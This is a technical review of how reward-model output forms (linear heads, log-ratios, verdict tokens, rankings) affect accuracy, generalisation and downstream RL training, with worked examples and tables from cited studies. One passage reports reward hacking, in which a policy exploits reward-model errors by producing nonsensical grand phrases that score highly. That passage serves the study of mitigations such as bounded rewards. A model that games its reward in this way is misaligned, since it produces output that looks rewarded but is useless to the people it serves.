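A training step lengthens the representation of a chosen response if its reward is already positive, and of a rejected response if its reward is already negative. It shortens the others, and over many steps the lengths spread out. Many backbones limit this with a final normalisation layer that rescales the vector. But the layer then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, so lengths can still differ between responses.

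A wide spread of representation lengths can make the reward misleading. Suppose ‖u‖ is 1, and a good response has a representation of length 10 with cos θ = 0.5, while a slightly worse one has length 15 and cos θ = 0.4. The worse response gets a reward of 6 and the better one gets 5, even though the better one's representation is more closely aligned with the head's learned direction.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, call the excessive spread of these lengths the main source of over-optimisation in reward models. They use "over-optimisation" to mean that accuracy keeps rising on the training data and on similar pairs but falls on unfamiliar ones. Their four test conditions differ in whether the prompts are new and whether the responses come from language models that did not supply the training responses. A "gold" reward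 model replaces human annotators, so the labels follow the same standard in all four.

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, penalises the reward model if the rewards in a training batch do not sum to zero. A simple penalty of this kind is

λ · ( average of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) over the N pairs in the batch )²

where λ sets its strength. Over random batches, the average penalty equals λ · (m² + v/N), where m is the mean of the pairs' reward sums and v is their variance. The first term fixes the overall offset. The second discourages pairs whose two rewards are both unusually high or both unusually low. Neither term limits the difference within a pair, since rewards of 50 and −50 add up to zero.

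Hong and colleagues report that their regularised models were more robust than plain Bradley-Terry models in all four conditions, and that an 8-billion-parameter version gained over 5% on RM-Bench. These results are consistent with their explanation but don't by themselves show that the lengths were the cause, because the penalty acts on the rewards and changes the lengths only indirectly.

*BaseReward* tried a similar penalty and got the opposite result. As the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 0.1, accuracy fell on various measures. But this penalty squares each pair's reward sum before averaging, so it equals λ · (m² + v) and penalises the variance N times as strongly. It can also conflict with the correct ranking. In the earlier example, three responses have rewards of 10, 0 and −10, and the middle one wins one comparison and loses another. The two pairs have sums of 10 and −10, which cancel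 in a batch, but the per-pair penalty is 100λ for each. Both sums can be zero only if the best and worst responses get the same reward.

This difference could explain the conflicting results, as could the use of images and other training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tried to counter a preference for long answers by dividing each reward by the logarithm of the response's length, but found no improvement.

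### A random head on a trained backbone

Developers initialise a linear head by drawing each weight of u at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(D + 1), according to Hong and colleagues, who trace the practice to Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Huang and colleagues (2024). The vector's length is then about 1 for any model size, so rewards at the start of training have a similar scale in small and large models. With D = 4,096, a typical weight is about 0.016.

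The random direction contains no information about quality, but it affects the backbone from the first step because training pushes the representations along u. In the earlier example, "yes" is represented by (1.0, 0.4) and "no" by (−0.8, 0.6), so the first coordinate already separates agreement from disagreement. But if u starts at (0.1, −0.9), training mostly changes the second coordinate, lowering it for "yes" and raising it for "no".

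The unseen responses "certainly", (0.9, 0.7), and "nope", (−0.7, 0.3), start with rewards of −0.54 and −0.34, so "nope" incorrectly has the higher reward. If the changes in the backbone affect only the training responses, the model can reach a low loss on "yes" and "no" without correcting this. Training also turns u towards a more useful direction, so the outcome depends on whether the head or the backbone learns faster. In the earlier example, where u started at zero, the first step would have changed only the head.

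Yang and colleagues credit this idea, that a random head can distort pretrained features, to work on image classifiers by Kumar and colleagues. They checked it for preference learning by comparing a frozen backbone with a trainable one, using pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large mixture of preference datasets. The other two test sets were HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench. Accuracy in per cent was:

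| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Trainable backbone | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Trainable, with text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trainable backbone | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Trainable, with text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
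| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Trainable backbone | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Trainable, with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, training the backbone instead of freezing it raised accuracy on familiar data by 3.9 points and lowered it on HHH-Alignment by 3.7 points. Accuracy on MT-Bench hardly changed, so the evidence of harm comes from one test set. The two models also had different heads, non-linear on the frozen backbone and linear on the trainable one. With 40,000 or more pairs, the model with the trainable backbone did better on every test.

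A random head doesn't always spoil the backbone's representations. In the short runs of Razin and colleagues, linear heads ranked reworded responses fairly well, even though it seems this damage should have been severe. If the runs used the usual initialisation, the head's weights could move by only about 2% of their typical starting size, so the backbone had to adapt to an almost unchanged random direction.

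### Keeping the language-modelling head

The rows "with text loss" show the method that Yang and colleagues propose, the Generalizable Reward Model. It keeps the unembedding matrix alongside the reward head and trains both on the same hidden representations:

loss = (1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text loss

The text loss discourages the backbone from discarding information it needs to predict words, much as the joint objective did for the verifiers of 2021. The simplest version uses only the chosen response:

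text loss = −ln σ( β · ln π(y⁺ | x) )

With β = 0.1 and a response whose log-probability is −200, the sigmoid's input is −20 and the loss is almost exactly 20. For long responses, this loss is therefore the ordinary language-modelling loss multiplied by β, and the default α of 0.01 is equivalent to a weight of 0.001 on the ordinary loss. When Yang and colleagues tried the ordinary loss with weights of 0.001 and 0.005, the smaller weight usually worked better, as this calculation would suggest.

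The method is motivated by a hypothetical reward model that trains against an adversarial policy. Substituting the closed-form expression for the optimal policy, which DPO also uses, turns this objective into the Bradley-Terry loss plus two text losses, one of which is the DPO loss. But that expression ties the policy to the reward, whereas the method gives the language-modelling head its own weights, so the derivation motivates the method without guaranteeing that it works.

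With 40,000 pairs, the text loss raised accuracy by 2.7 points on familiar data and 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment. Using the DPO loss as the text loss raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment by 1.3 points. With 400,000 pairs, the two versions were nearly equal.

These figures compare a two-layer head with a linear baseline, so they include any effect of the extra layer. The RewardBench results also include a linear head with the text loss, which gives a cleaner comparison:

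| Backbone | Training pairs | Linear head | Linear head with text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.2 | 78.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.5 |

The text loss helped in all four cases. Much of the largest gain, 10.1 points, came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. But reasoning accuracy seems unstable. With the same backbone and data, adding a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss lowered it to 43.6%, while label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, raised it to 79.7%. The evidence that the text loss helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

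A developer can also protect the backbone by penalising changes to its weights. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, which can make a pretrained model forget what it has learned. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) adds a reward head to a language model that must still generate text, and pulls the weights towards the values they had before reward training instead of towards zero.

*reWordBench* (2025) uses another penalty, which trains reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. On RewardBench's Chat Hard section, this roughly halved the accuracy lost when inputs were transformed. It also helped with transformations other than paraphrase. Sensitivity to wording therefore depends on the training objective as well as on whether the model uses a linear head or a log-ratio, so a comparison of output forms should hold such penalties fixed.

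### Which token the head reads

In most language models, the representation at each token depends only on that token and the text before it. Only the last token's representation can depend on the whole response, so a linear head normally takes that one as its input.

Finding the last token is a common source of programming errors. Responses in a batch differ in length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If it adds them on the right and reads the final position of every row, the head scores a padding token for all but the longest responses. The software must find the end of each response, usually from a special end-of-text token.

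Some developers also use the end-of-text token for padding. Software that finds the end of a response by stepping back one position from the first padding token will then read the reward one token too early. Excluding padding from the language-modelling loss will also exclude the end-of-text token, so the policy may never learn to stop. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* uses separate tokens for the two purposes and reads the reward at the end-of-text token.

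A response cut off at the length limit has no end-of-text token, so the head must score the representation at an ordinary word, which it never did in training. Its scores can then be poor even if the response otherwise resembles the training data. A head trained to score every token, like one of the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues, is less prone to this problem.

These choices determine the vector h(x, y), though none of them appears in the formula ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩. Two groups could therefore report results for the same output form while applying their heads to different representations.

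### Differences between seeds

Two training runs with the same data, backbone and settings can still produce different reward models, because the random seed determines the head's starting vector and the order of the examples. Averaging the rewards of several models can reveal the effect, since averaging would change nothing if all of them made the same errors.

Yang and colleagues trained three linear-head models with different seeds and averaged their scores. Compared with a single model, the improvement in accuracy, in percentage points, was:

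| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 400,000 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

In both rows, the gain is larger on the two unfamiliar test sets, which suggests that the models' errors differ more there. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of disagreement in *Helping or Herding?*, where reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data gave very different rewards once responses shifted away from that data. They also found that averaging helped more when the models came from separate pretraining runs than when only the seed for reward training differed, so models that share a backbone also share some of its errors.

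Running several seeds therefore matters most when comparing how well heads generalise. With one run per head, a lead of two or three points on unfamiliar data is about as large as the gain from averaging three runs of the same head.

### The same training on different backbones

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, reversed the usual matched comparison by changing the backbone and keeping the output form, data and settings the same. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". They then compared the ranks of "agency" words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), with those of "communion" words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

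Among ten leading public reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. In one pair with the same developer and preference data, the Gemma model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom". The pattern reversed, as expected, when the question asked for the worst thing.

The original language models show the same difference before any reward training. To find the words that separate them most, Christian and colleagues treated one model as if it were the trained version of the other, and computed a log-ratio reward. The plain log-ratio gave large values to tokens that neither model would ever produce. If one model gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the other 10⁻⁶, the log-ratio is 6.9. They therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

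½ · (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

The rare token now scores about 0.000003, while a token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 scores 0.48. For the change from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to a 3-billion-parameter Llama, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest.

To see how long this difference lasts, they trained their own linear-head reward models from these two backbones with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap substantially, and even then a Qwen backbone remained different from both Llama and Gemma.

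The gap was still striking in publicly released models that Yang and colleagues had trained with their text loss on more than 630,000 pairs. One might expect this from a loss that preserves pretrained representations, because it cannot keep the useful ones while dropping the biases. Christian and colleagues caution that they did not isolate the effect of the text loss.

One-word answers to questions about values are unlike most preference data, so the backbone probably influences them more than it influences the ranking of two ordinary chat responses. But the backbone also greatly affects results on standard tests. In *BaseReward*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat InternVL3-8B by 93.5% to 83.7% on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, but lost to it by 75.8% to 84.0% on the text-only RewardBench. Both gaps are larger than the 5.8 points between the best head and the linear one.

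### What the head's weights reveal about the backbone

A linear head is a single vector, u. Attribution uses u to split a reward into contributions from different parts of the backbone. The final hidden representation is a sum of terms, one from the input embedding and one from each attention and MLP sublayer (the two kinds of processing step in every layer). If the final normalisation is treated as part of the head, the inner product of u with each term gives that term's contribution to the reward.

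*reward-lens* compares attribution with a causal test, activation patching. The test replaces one sublayer's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected response, then measures how much the reward changes. If attribution identified the important sublayers, the two methods should rank them similarly. Across 64 sublayers, the average rank correlation was −0.256 in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and −0.027 in ArmoRM.

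Attribution and removal can rank sublayers differently. Suppose an early sublayer adds 1 to the reward, and a later one takes its output as input and adds twice that amount. Attribution assigns 1 to the early sublayer and 2 to the later one. Removing the later sublayer lowers the reward by 2, but removing the early one lowers it by 3, because that also removes the later one's input.

In one Skywork pair, attribution gave the most weight to the last MLP sublayer, at 5.60, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP sublayer changed the reward by 30.31. The paper suggests that other paths through the network compensate when a late sublayer changes, but that can't explain the result for the last one, which has no sublayer after it. More likely, it adds nearly the same amount to both responses, which makes the reward larger without affecting the ranking. The Bradley-Terry loss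 does nothing to remove such a shared contribution.

The correlations come from only three preference pairs per model, so their exact values are unreliable. Swapping the output of the first layers is also nearly the same as swapping the words themselves, which would change the reward greatly in almost any model. Still, the last sublayer shows why a developer can't tell from the head's weights alone which parts of the backbone determine a ranking.

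## How the output form affects a model trained on the reward

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, as does labelling pairs for another round of DPO. Lin and colleagues got more improvement from that extra round when the pairs were labelled by a reward model with a linear head than by one that used a log-ratio. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the differences between scores, which determine how strongly each update favours one response over another. Two reward models with the same ranking accuracy can therefore train quite different policies.

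### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, relate the speed of training to the reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, this is

Var(x) = E[ ( r(x, y) − m )² ]

where the average runs over responses y that π generates, and m is their mean reward. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently generated responses. Responses that the policy almost never produces hardly affect it, however extreme their rewards are.

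In this invented example, responses A to D are in order of true quality. The policy generates A and B half the time each and almost never generates C or D.

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.90 | −1.00 | 6 of 6 | 0.0001 |
| Inaccurate model | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 3 of 6 | 0.25 |

Suppose the policy has one adjustable logit per response. The slope of the expected reward with respect to A's logit is A's probability times the amount by which A's reward exceeds the mean reward. This is 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.005 for the accurate model and 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 for the inaccurate one, so the policy initially moves towards A 50 times faster with the inaccurate model.

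Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models that follow the exact gradient in very small steps. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. A variance 1,000 times lower makes this minimum time 10 times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores. It holds because low variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the initial gradient, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly.

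For policies with one logit per response, they also prove that training is arbitrarily slow with some perfectly accurate reward models and fast with some almost entirely inaccurate ones. A developer therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a reward model will train a policy quickly, although the result does not mean that accurate models are usually slow.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, and varied the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy itself, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order, so it had perfect accuracy. With all rewards on a common scale, the sixth model had a reward variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained models, which ranked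 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly.

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For about the first two epochs, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect models and could fall.

After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a rank correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The published values fit a sample of only six reward models, five trained and one artificial. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five trained models in the same order, so the negative correlation with accuracy depends on the artificial model.

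High reward variance does not make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested, and the reward it assigned rose the most. The true reward did not rise correspondingly, because the model was too inaccurate. The best reward model differed between policies, which is expected if the variance depends on what the policy generates.

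These experiments vary the training data and the spacing of the scores, not the output form, but the form can affect the spacing. For example, verdict-token models trained on maths gave the two responses in a chat pair much closer scores than linear heads did, though fixed test pairs are only a rough guide to the variance of the scores under a policy.

### Small differences near the top of the scale

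A probability can compress differences that are clear in the log-odds. Suppose a verdict-token model gives two good responses log-odds of 3.9 and 3.5. The sigmoid turns these into "Yes" probabilities of 0.980 and 0.971. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how much this matters:

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) · exp( ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) / β )

With β = 0.1, the last factor, by which training multiplies the odds between the two responses, is:

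| Log-odds of the two responses | Factor with log-odds as reward | Probabilities | Factor with probabilities as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 and 3.5 | 55 | 0.980 and 0.971 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 and −0.2 | 55 | 0.550 and 0.450 | 2.7 |

A policy that initially gave the two good responses equal probability would, after training, choose the better one 98% of the time if the reward is the log-odds, and 52% of the time if the reward is the probability.

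Lowering β can't fix this, because the sigmoid compresses some differences much more than others and β scales them all by the same factor. At β = 0.0024, training on the probabilities would multiply the odds between the two good responses by about 55, but the odds between the two middling ones by more than 10¹⁸.

### What normalisation within a group repairs

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning, samples several responses to a prompt and replaces each reward rᵢ with an advantage:

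Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / s

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. *RRC* shows that multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the advantages unchanged. So a reward model whose scores all lie between 0.970 and 0.980 can still produce advantages of normal size. If the group consists only of the two good responses above, their advantages are 1 and −1 whether the reward is the probability or the log-odds.

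Uneven compression remains, as a third response with log-odds of −1 makes clear:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3.9 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Advantage from log-odds | 0.80 | 0.62 | −1.41 |
| Probability | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.269 |
| Advantage from probability | 0.72 | 0.69 | −1.41 |

The gap between the two good responses is 0.18 with log-odds and 0.03 with probabilities. A policy trained on probabilities still learns to avoid the bad response but learns much less about which good response is better.

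Normalisation also enlarges meaningless differences. If two equally good responses get scores that differ by 0.001 because of noise, their advantages are still 1 and −1. If a judge gives every response in the group the same whole number, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

Razin and colleagues note that when the reward variance is low, the gradient estimated from a few samples may be mostly noise, and multiplying all rewards by a constant scales up that noise too. In their preliminary experiments, this scaling did not change the trends.

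### When a bound protects the policy

Compressing rewards is useful if the largest differences between them are the least trustworthy. A policy can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy that was asked to help with a presentation on computer chips in aerospace and defence. It replied with grand phrases about cosmic threads and celestial gardens, which made no sense but had become associated with high reward during training.

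Fu and colleagues argue that the reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares the response y with a response y₀ from the reference model:

reward for training = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) )

This reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that the response y beats the reference response y₀. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98. Another 4 points add less than 0.02, so a hack that gets an extreme raw score gains little over a good honest answer.

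They also give a reason specific to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm they mainly use. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come at each point in a response. Very large rewards make these predictions harder to learn, and the critic's errors affect the policy's updates.

The main experiment trained a policy based on Gemma2-2B for one epoch, using rewards from a linear-head reward model with about 70% ranking accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the policy's answers with those of the starting model, with a correction for length.

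| Reward for training | Win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 |
| Standardised by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 |

The clipped reward is bounded, but the policy trained on it collapsed, so a bound is evidently not enough to prevent collapse. The clipping limits move up with the running mean, so there is no fixed maximum for a policy that keeps raising its raw score. PAR, by contrast, always measures progress from the same reference model.

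The weak KL penalty in these runs, with a coefficient of 0.005, also contributed to the raw score's near-total failure. In a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the raw reward and improved the win rate. PAR's lead over the raw reward would therefore probably be smaller than in the table if the penalty were well chosen.

The bound also doesn't make the best possible policy safe. At a coefficient of 0.005, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of a response with reward 1.0 over one with reward 0.8 by e⁴⁰. If the 1.0 comes from a hack, a policy trained to the end would still produce the hack. PAR's benefit must come from how training proceeds before that point, and Fu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They found little improvement in the best checkpoint, but the period of good checkpoints lasted longer, so it mattered less exactly when training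 stopped.

A ceiling of 1 has some empirical support. The reward model's preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements well up to a PAR value of about 0.8, but matched them poorly above that. A PAR value of 0.8 means the response's raw reward is only 1.4 higher than the reference response's.

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison on helpfulness dialogues with four base models. With PPO, the policies based on Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when trained on raw rewards but stayed stable with PAR. PAR mattered less with GRPO, which has no critic and normalises the rewards. The Llama policy trained with GRPO ended with a win rate of about 62% with PAR and 52% with raw rewards, but Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw rewards, at 84% against 81%. The Llama policy reached about 74% when trained with DPO instead.

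Verdict-token rewards already lie between 0 and 1, but unlike PAR they don't subtract a reference score before applying the sigmoid to the log-odds. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a sigmoid without the reference score did much worse than PAR. A policy whose responses already have log-odds near 3.5 starts on the flat part of the sigmoid. If the reference response also scores 3.5, subtracting it turns log-odds of 3.9 and 3.5 into rewards of 0.60 and 0.50. At β = 0.1, that multiplies the policy's odds of giving the first response over the second by 2.7 instead of 1.1.

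Centring thus partly reconciles the two arguments. It keeps the rewards for the policy's current responses far enough apart, as Razin and colleagues recommend, and still limits the rewards for extreme scores. As the policy improves, its responses move onto the flat part of the reward curve and learning slows. Fu and colleagues use that levelling-off as a signal to stop training.

### Turning rankings into rewards

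*RRC* tests what happens when a better ranker supplies the reward. Wang and colleagues had trained a linear head and a written-judgement model from the same backbone and 40,500 preference pairs, and the written-judgement model ranked responses better. They then used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy with GRPO. For the written-judgement model, the reward was the probability it gave to the label marking the sampled response as better than the policy's own most likely response.

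Most of the written-judgement model's ranking advantage disappeared when a policy was trained on its reward. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 31.4% with the written-judgement model and 30.5% with the linear head. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the win rates were 35.8% and 33.2%, but the written-judgement policy did slightly worse on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, and on two tests of knowledge and maths.

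Wang and colleagues blame the probabilities, which the written reasoning pushes close to 0 or 1. In a related model that judged single responses, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. If six of eight sampled responses get nearly 1 and two get nearly 0, GRPO gives the six almost equal advantages of about 0.58, so the policy can't learn which of the six is best. Leaving out the reasoning gave less extreme probabilities but didn't consistently improve the results.

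Their remedy uses only the verdicts. In self-competitive ranking, the model compares every pair of sampled responses, and each response earns 0.1 for every comparison it wins. In anchor-guided ranking, the model compares each response with a fixed set of responses that a reference policy generated in advance, and each win also earns 0.1. The model can judge each comparison eight times and take a majority vote. If the verdicts form a cycle, a further procedure looks for the order that overrules the fewest votes.

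| Reward for training | AlpacaEval 2, 3B reward model | WildBench, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B reward model | WildBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 30.5 | 48.7 | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| Label probability | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| Label probability, no reasoning | 32.4 | 51.7 | 35.1 | 50.1 |
| Self-competitive ranking | 36.4 | 55.6 | 38.7 | 56.6 |
| Anchor-guided ranking | 35.8 | 56.8 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
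| Anchor-guided, eight votes | 37.5 | 58.2 | 41.3 | 59.8 |

The improvement is fairly consistent across benchmarks and also appears with a Qwen policy. Extra computation does not seem to explain it. When the probability method used as many judgements as the ranking methods, it reached at most 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while self-competitive ranking reached 36.4% without voting. But part of the gain may come from having more opponents, because the probability method compares every response with a single reference and the ranking methods use several.

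The experiments lack an important control, which is to turn a linear head's scores into ranks and reward each response by the number of others it outscores. This would take almost no extra compute. If it helped as much, the benefit would come from using ranks and not from the written-judgement model. Without this test, the results show that rankings are a better way to use these written-judgement models, but not how much of the benefit comes from these models ranking responses better than a linear head does.

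Wang and colleagues argue that reward differences should be proportional to differences in quality, and that win counts have this property. The second claim is doubtful for self-competitive ranking, because if the verdicts among eight responses are consistent, the win counts are always 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, whether the responses are nearly equal or far apart in quality. The method's success suggests that a reliable order may matter more than accurate spacing between rewards. Anchor-guided ranking can preserve some of the spacing, since two similar responses will beat mostly the same anchors.

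Performance fell when Wang and colleagues raised the reward per win above 1. They suggest that large rewards amplify noise, but under GRPO the size of the win reward alone should not matter, because normalisation cancels any constant factor. A likelier cause is that they add a second reward, worth 1, for following the required format when the policy writes out its reasoning. GRPO normalises the sum of the two, so the format reward counts for less as the win reward grows. The relative scale of the rewards therefore still matters when a developer combines several.

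### Splitting a log-ratio into steps

A single reward for a long mathematical solution does not show which steps helped. A process reward model scores each step, but it usually needs step labels, which are expensive. Some methods generate these labels automatically by continuing the solution several times from each step and checking how often the continuations reach the right answer. For a ten-step solution with eight continuations from each step, this takes 80 extra continuations.

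Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show that a log-ratio provides step scores without such labels. Because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, one can stop the sum at the end of step t:

q_t = β · ln( π(y₁…y_t | x) / π₀(y₁…y_t | x) )

The reward for step t is then q_t − q_{t−1}, the part of the sum that comes from that step's tokens. This difference is meaningful because q_t is related to the rewards of all the ways the solution could continue.

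To derive it, write the complete log-ratio reward as a product of two factors, one for the steps so far and one for the rest:

exp( r(x, y) / β ) = [ π(y₁…y_t | x) / π₀(y₁…y_t | x) ] · [ π(rest) / π₀(rest) ]

The probabilities of the rest are conditional on the prompt and the steps so far. Now average over continuations that the reference model generates. The first factor is the same for all of them. The average of the second is Σ π₀(rest) · π(rest) / π₀(rest) = Σ π(rest) = 1, because the probabilities of all continuations under π add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

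q_t = β · ln E[ exp( r(x, y) / β ) ]

The partial sum is an exponential average of the final reward over possible continuations. It gives extra weight to high rewards, so it is not the exact expectation, although Yuan and colleagues call it that. It lies between the ordinary average, which it approaches for large β, and the highest possible reward, which it approaches for small β.

q_t can be much higher than the ordinary average. Suppose the final reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and half of the continuations succeed. The ordinary average is 0.5, while q_t is 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.97 for β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues use. Even if only one continuation in a hundred succeeds, q_t is still 0.77 at β = 0.05. Yuan and colleagues argue that the position of q_t between the two extremes protects against the errors of both, but in these examples their β puts it much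 closer to the upper extreme.

The derivation holds for any two language models, even if π was not trained on correct labels. It guarantees only that the step scores agree with the model's own final rewards, so any errors in the log-ratio's rewards for complete solutions will also affect the step scores.

Other output forms can also get step scores from final labels, as Cobbe and colleagues did with verifiers that score every token. The log-ratio differs because its step scores follow from its formula, so training on complete responses is enough.

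### How well the step rewards work

Yuan and colleagues trained log-ratio models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each. The models scored each solution by its lowest step reward and picked the highest-scoring of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three generators. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved. The generators solved an average of 39.1% with a single attempt.

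| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio, DPO loss | 50.4 |
| Log-ratio, NCA loss | 49.4 |
| Log-ratio, separate right/wrong labels | 48.4 |
| Log-ratio, KTO loss | 45.7 |
| Step labels from continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 47.8 |
| Step labels from a trained verifier (AutoPSV) | 45.7 |
| Original Llama model's log-probability, no reward training | 45.8 |

NCA and KTO are other losses for preference data. The best log-ratio model beat Math-Shepherd by 2.6 points. Collecting data and training for the log-ratio model with right/wrong labels took about 1/39 of the computation that Math-Shepherd needed. Adding step labels afterwards did not improve the results, though those labels were noisy. The choice of loss mattered more than whether step labels were used, with a gap of 4.7 points between the best and worst log-ratio models. The last row also shows that the original model could already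 choose solutions fairly well.

These results do not test the step rewards as a training signal, because picking the best solution uses only the order of the scores. The same experiment also gives a reason for caution. When Yuan and colleagues had each log-ratio model solve maths problems itself, the version trained with DPO, which was the best reward model in the table, solved only 25.8%, compared with 45.2% for the original Llama. The KTO version was the worst reward model and the only one that improved as a solver, to 46.6%.

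A model can have one of these abilities without the other because the log-ratio measures only the change from the reference model. Razin and colleagues prove, in their paper comparing linear heads with log-ratios, that a log-ratio can score all correct responses above incorrect ones by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If that probability starts at one in a billion and δ equals β, it can stay below three in a billion.

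One test used the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. A log-ratio model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a linear head, even though the log-ratio model generated no correct routes.

A policy that trains on a log-ratio reward can inherit this weakness. The derivation of DPO implies that the best policy for a log-ratio reward is the reward model itself, if the KL penalty uses the same β and reference model. For the DPO version above, that policy would solve fewer problems than the original Llama. Splitting the reward into steps changes how quickly the policy learns but not which policy is best, because the step rewards add up to the same total. Developers may be able to avoid this result by stopping training early, choosing a different KL coefficient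 or repeatedly retraining the reward model on the policy's new solutions.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) later tested whether the step scores from Yuan and colleagues' method locate errors. It used ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The method averaged 23.8 out of 100 when the sigmoid of the partial sum served as the probability that a step was correct, and 25.4 when only the step's own tokens counted. The paper reports that its own method, which learns the value of partial solutions, scores higher under both rules.

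A model can score this low and still choose well among solutions, because it can give a wrong solution a low reward at a step other than the one that contains the mistake. Some of the shortfall may also come from the cut-off between right and wrong steps, since DPO training uses only reward differences and so does not make zero a meaningful cut-off.

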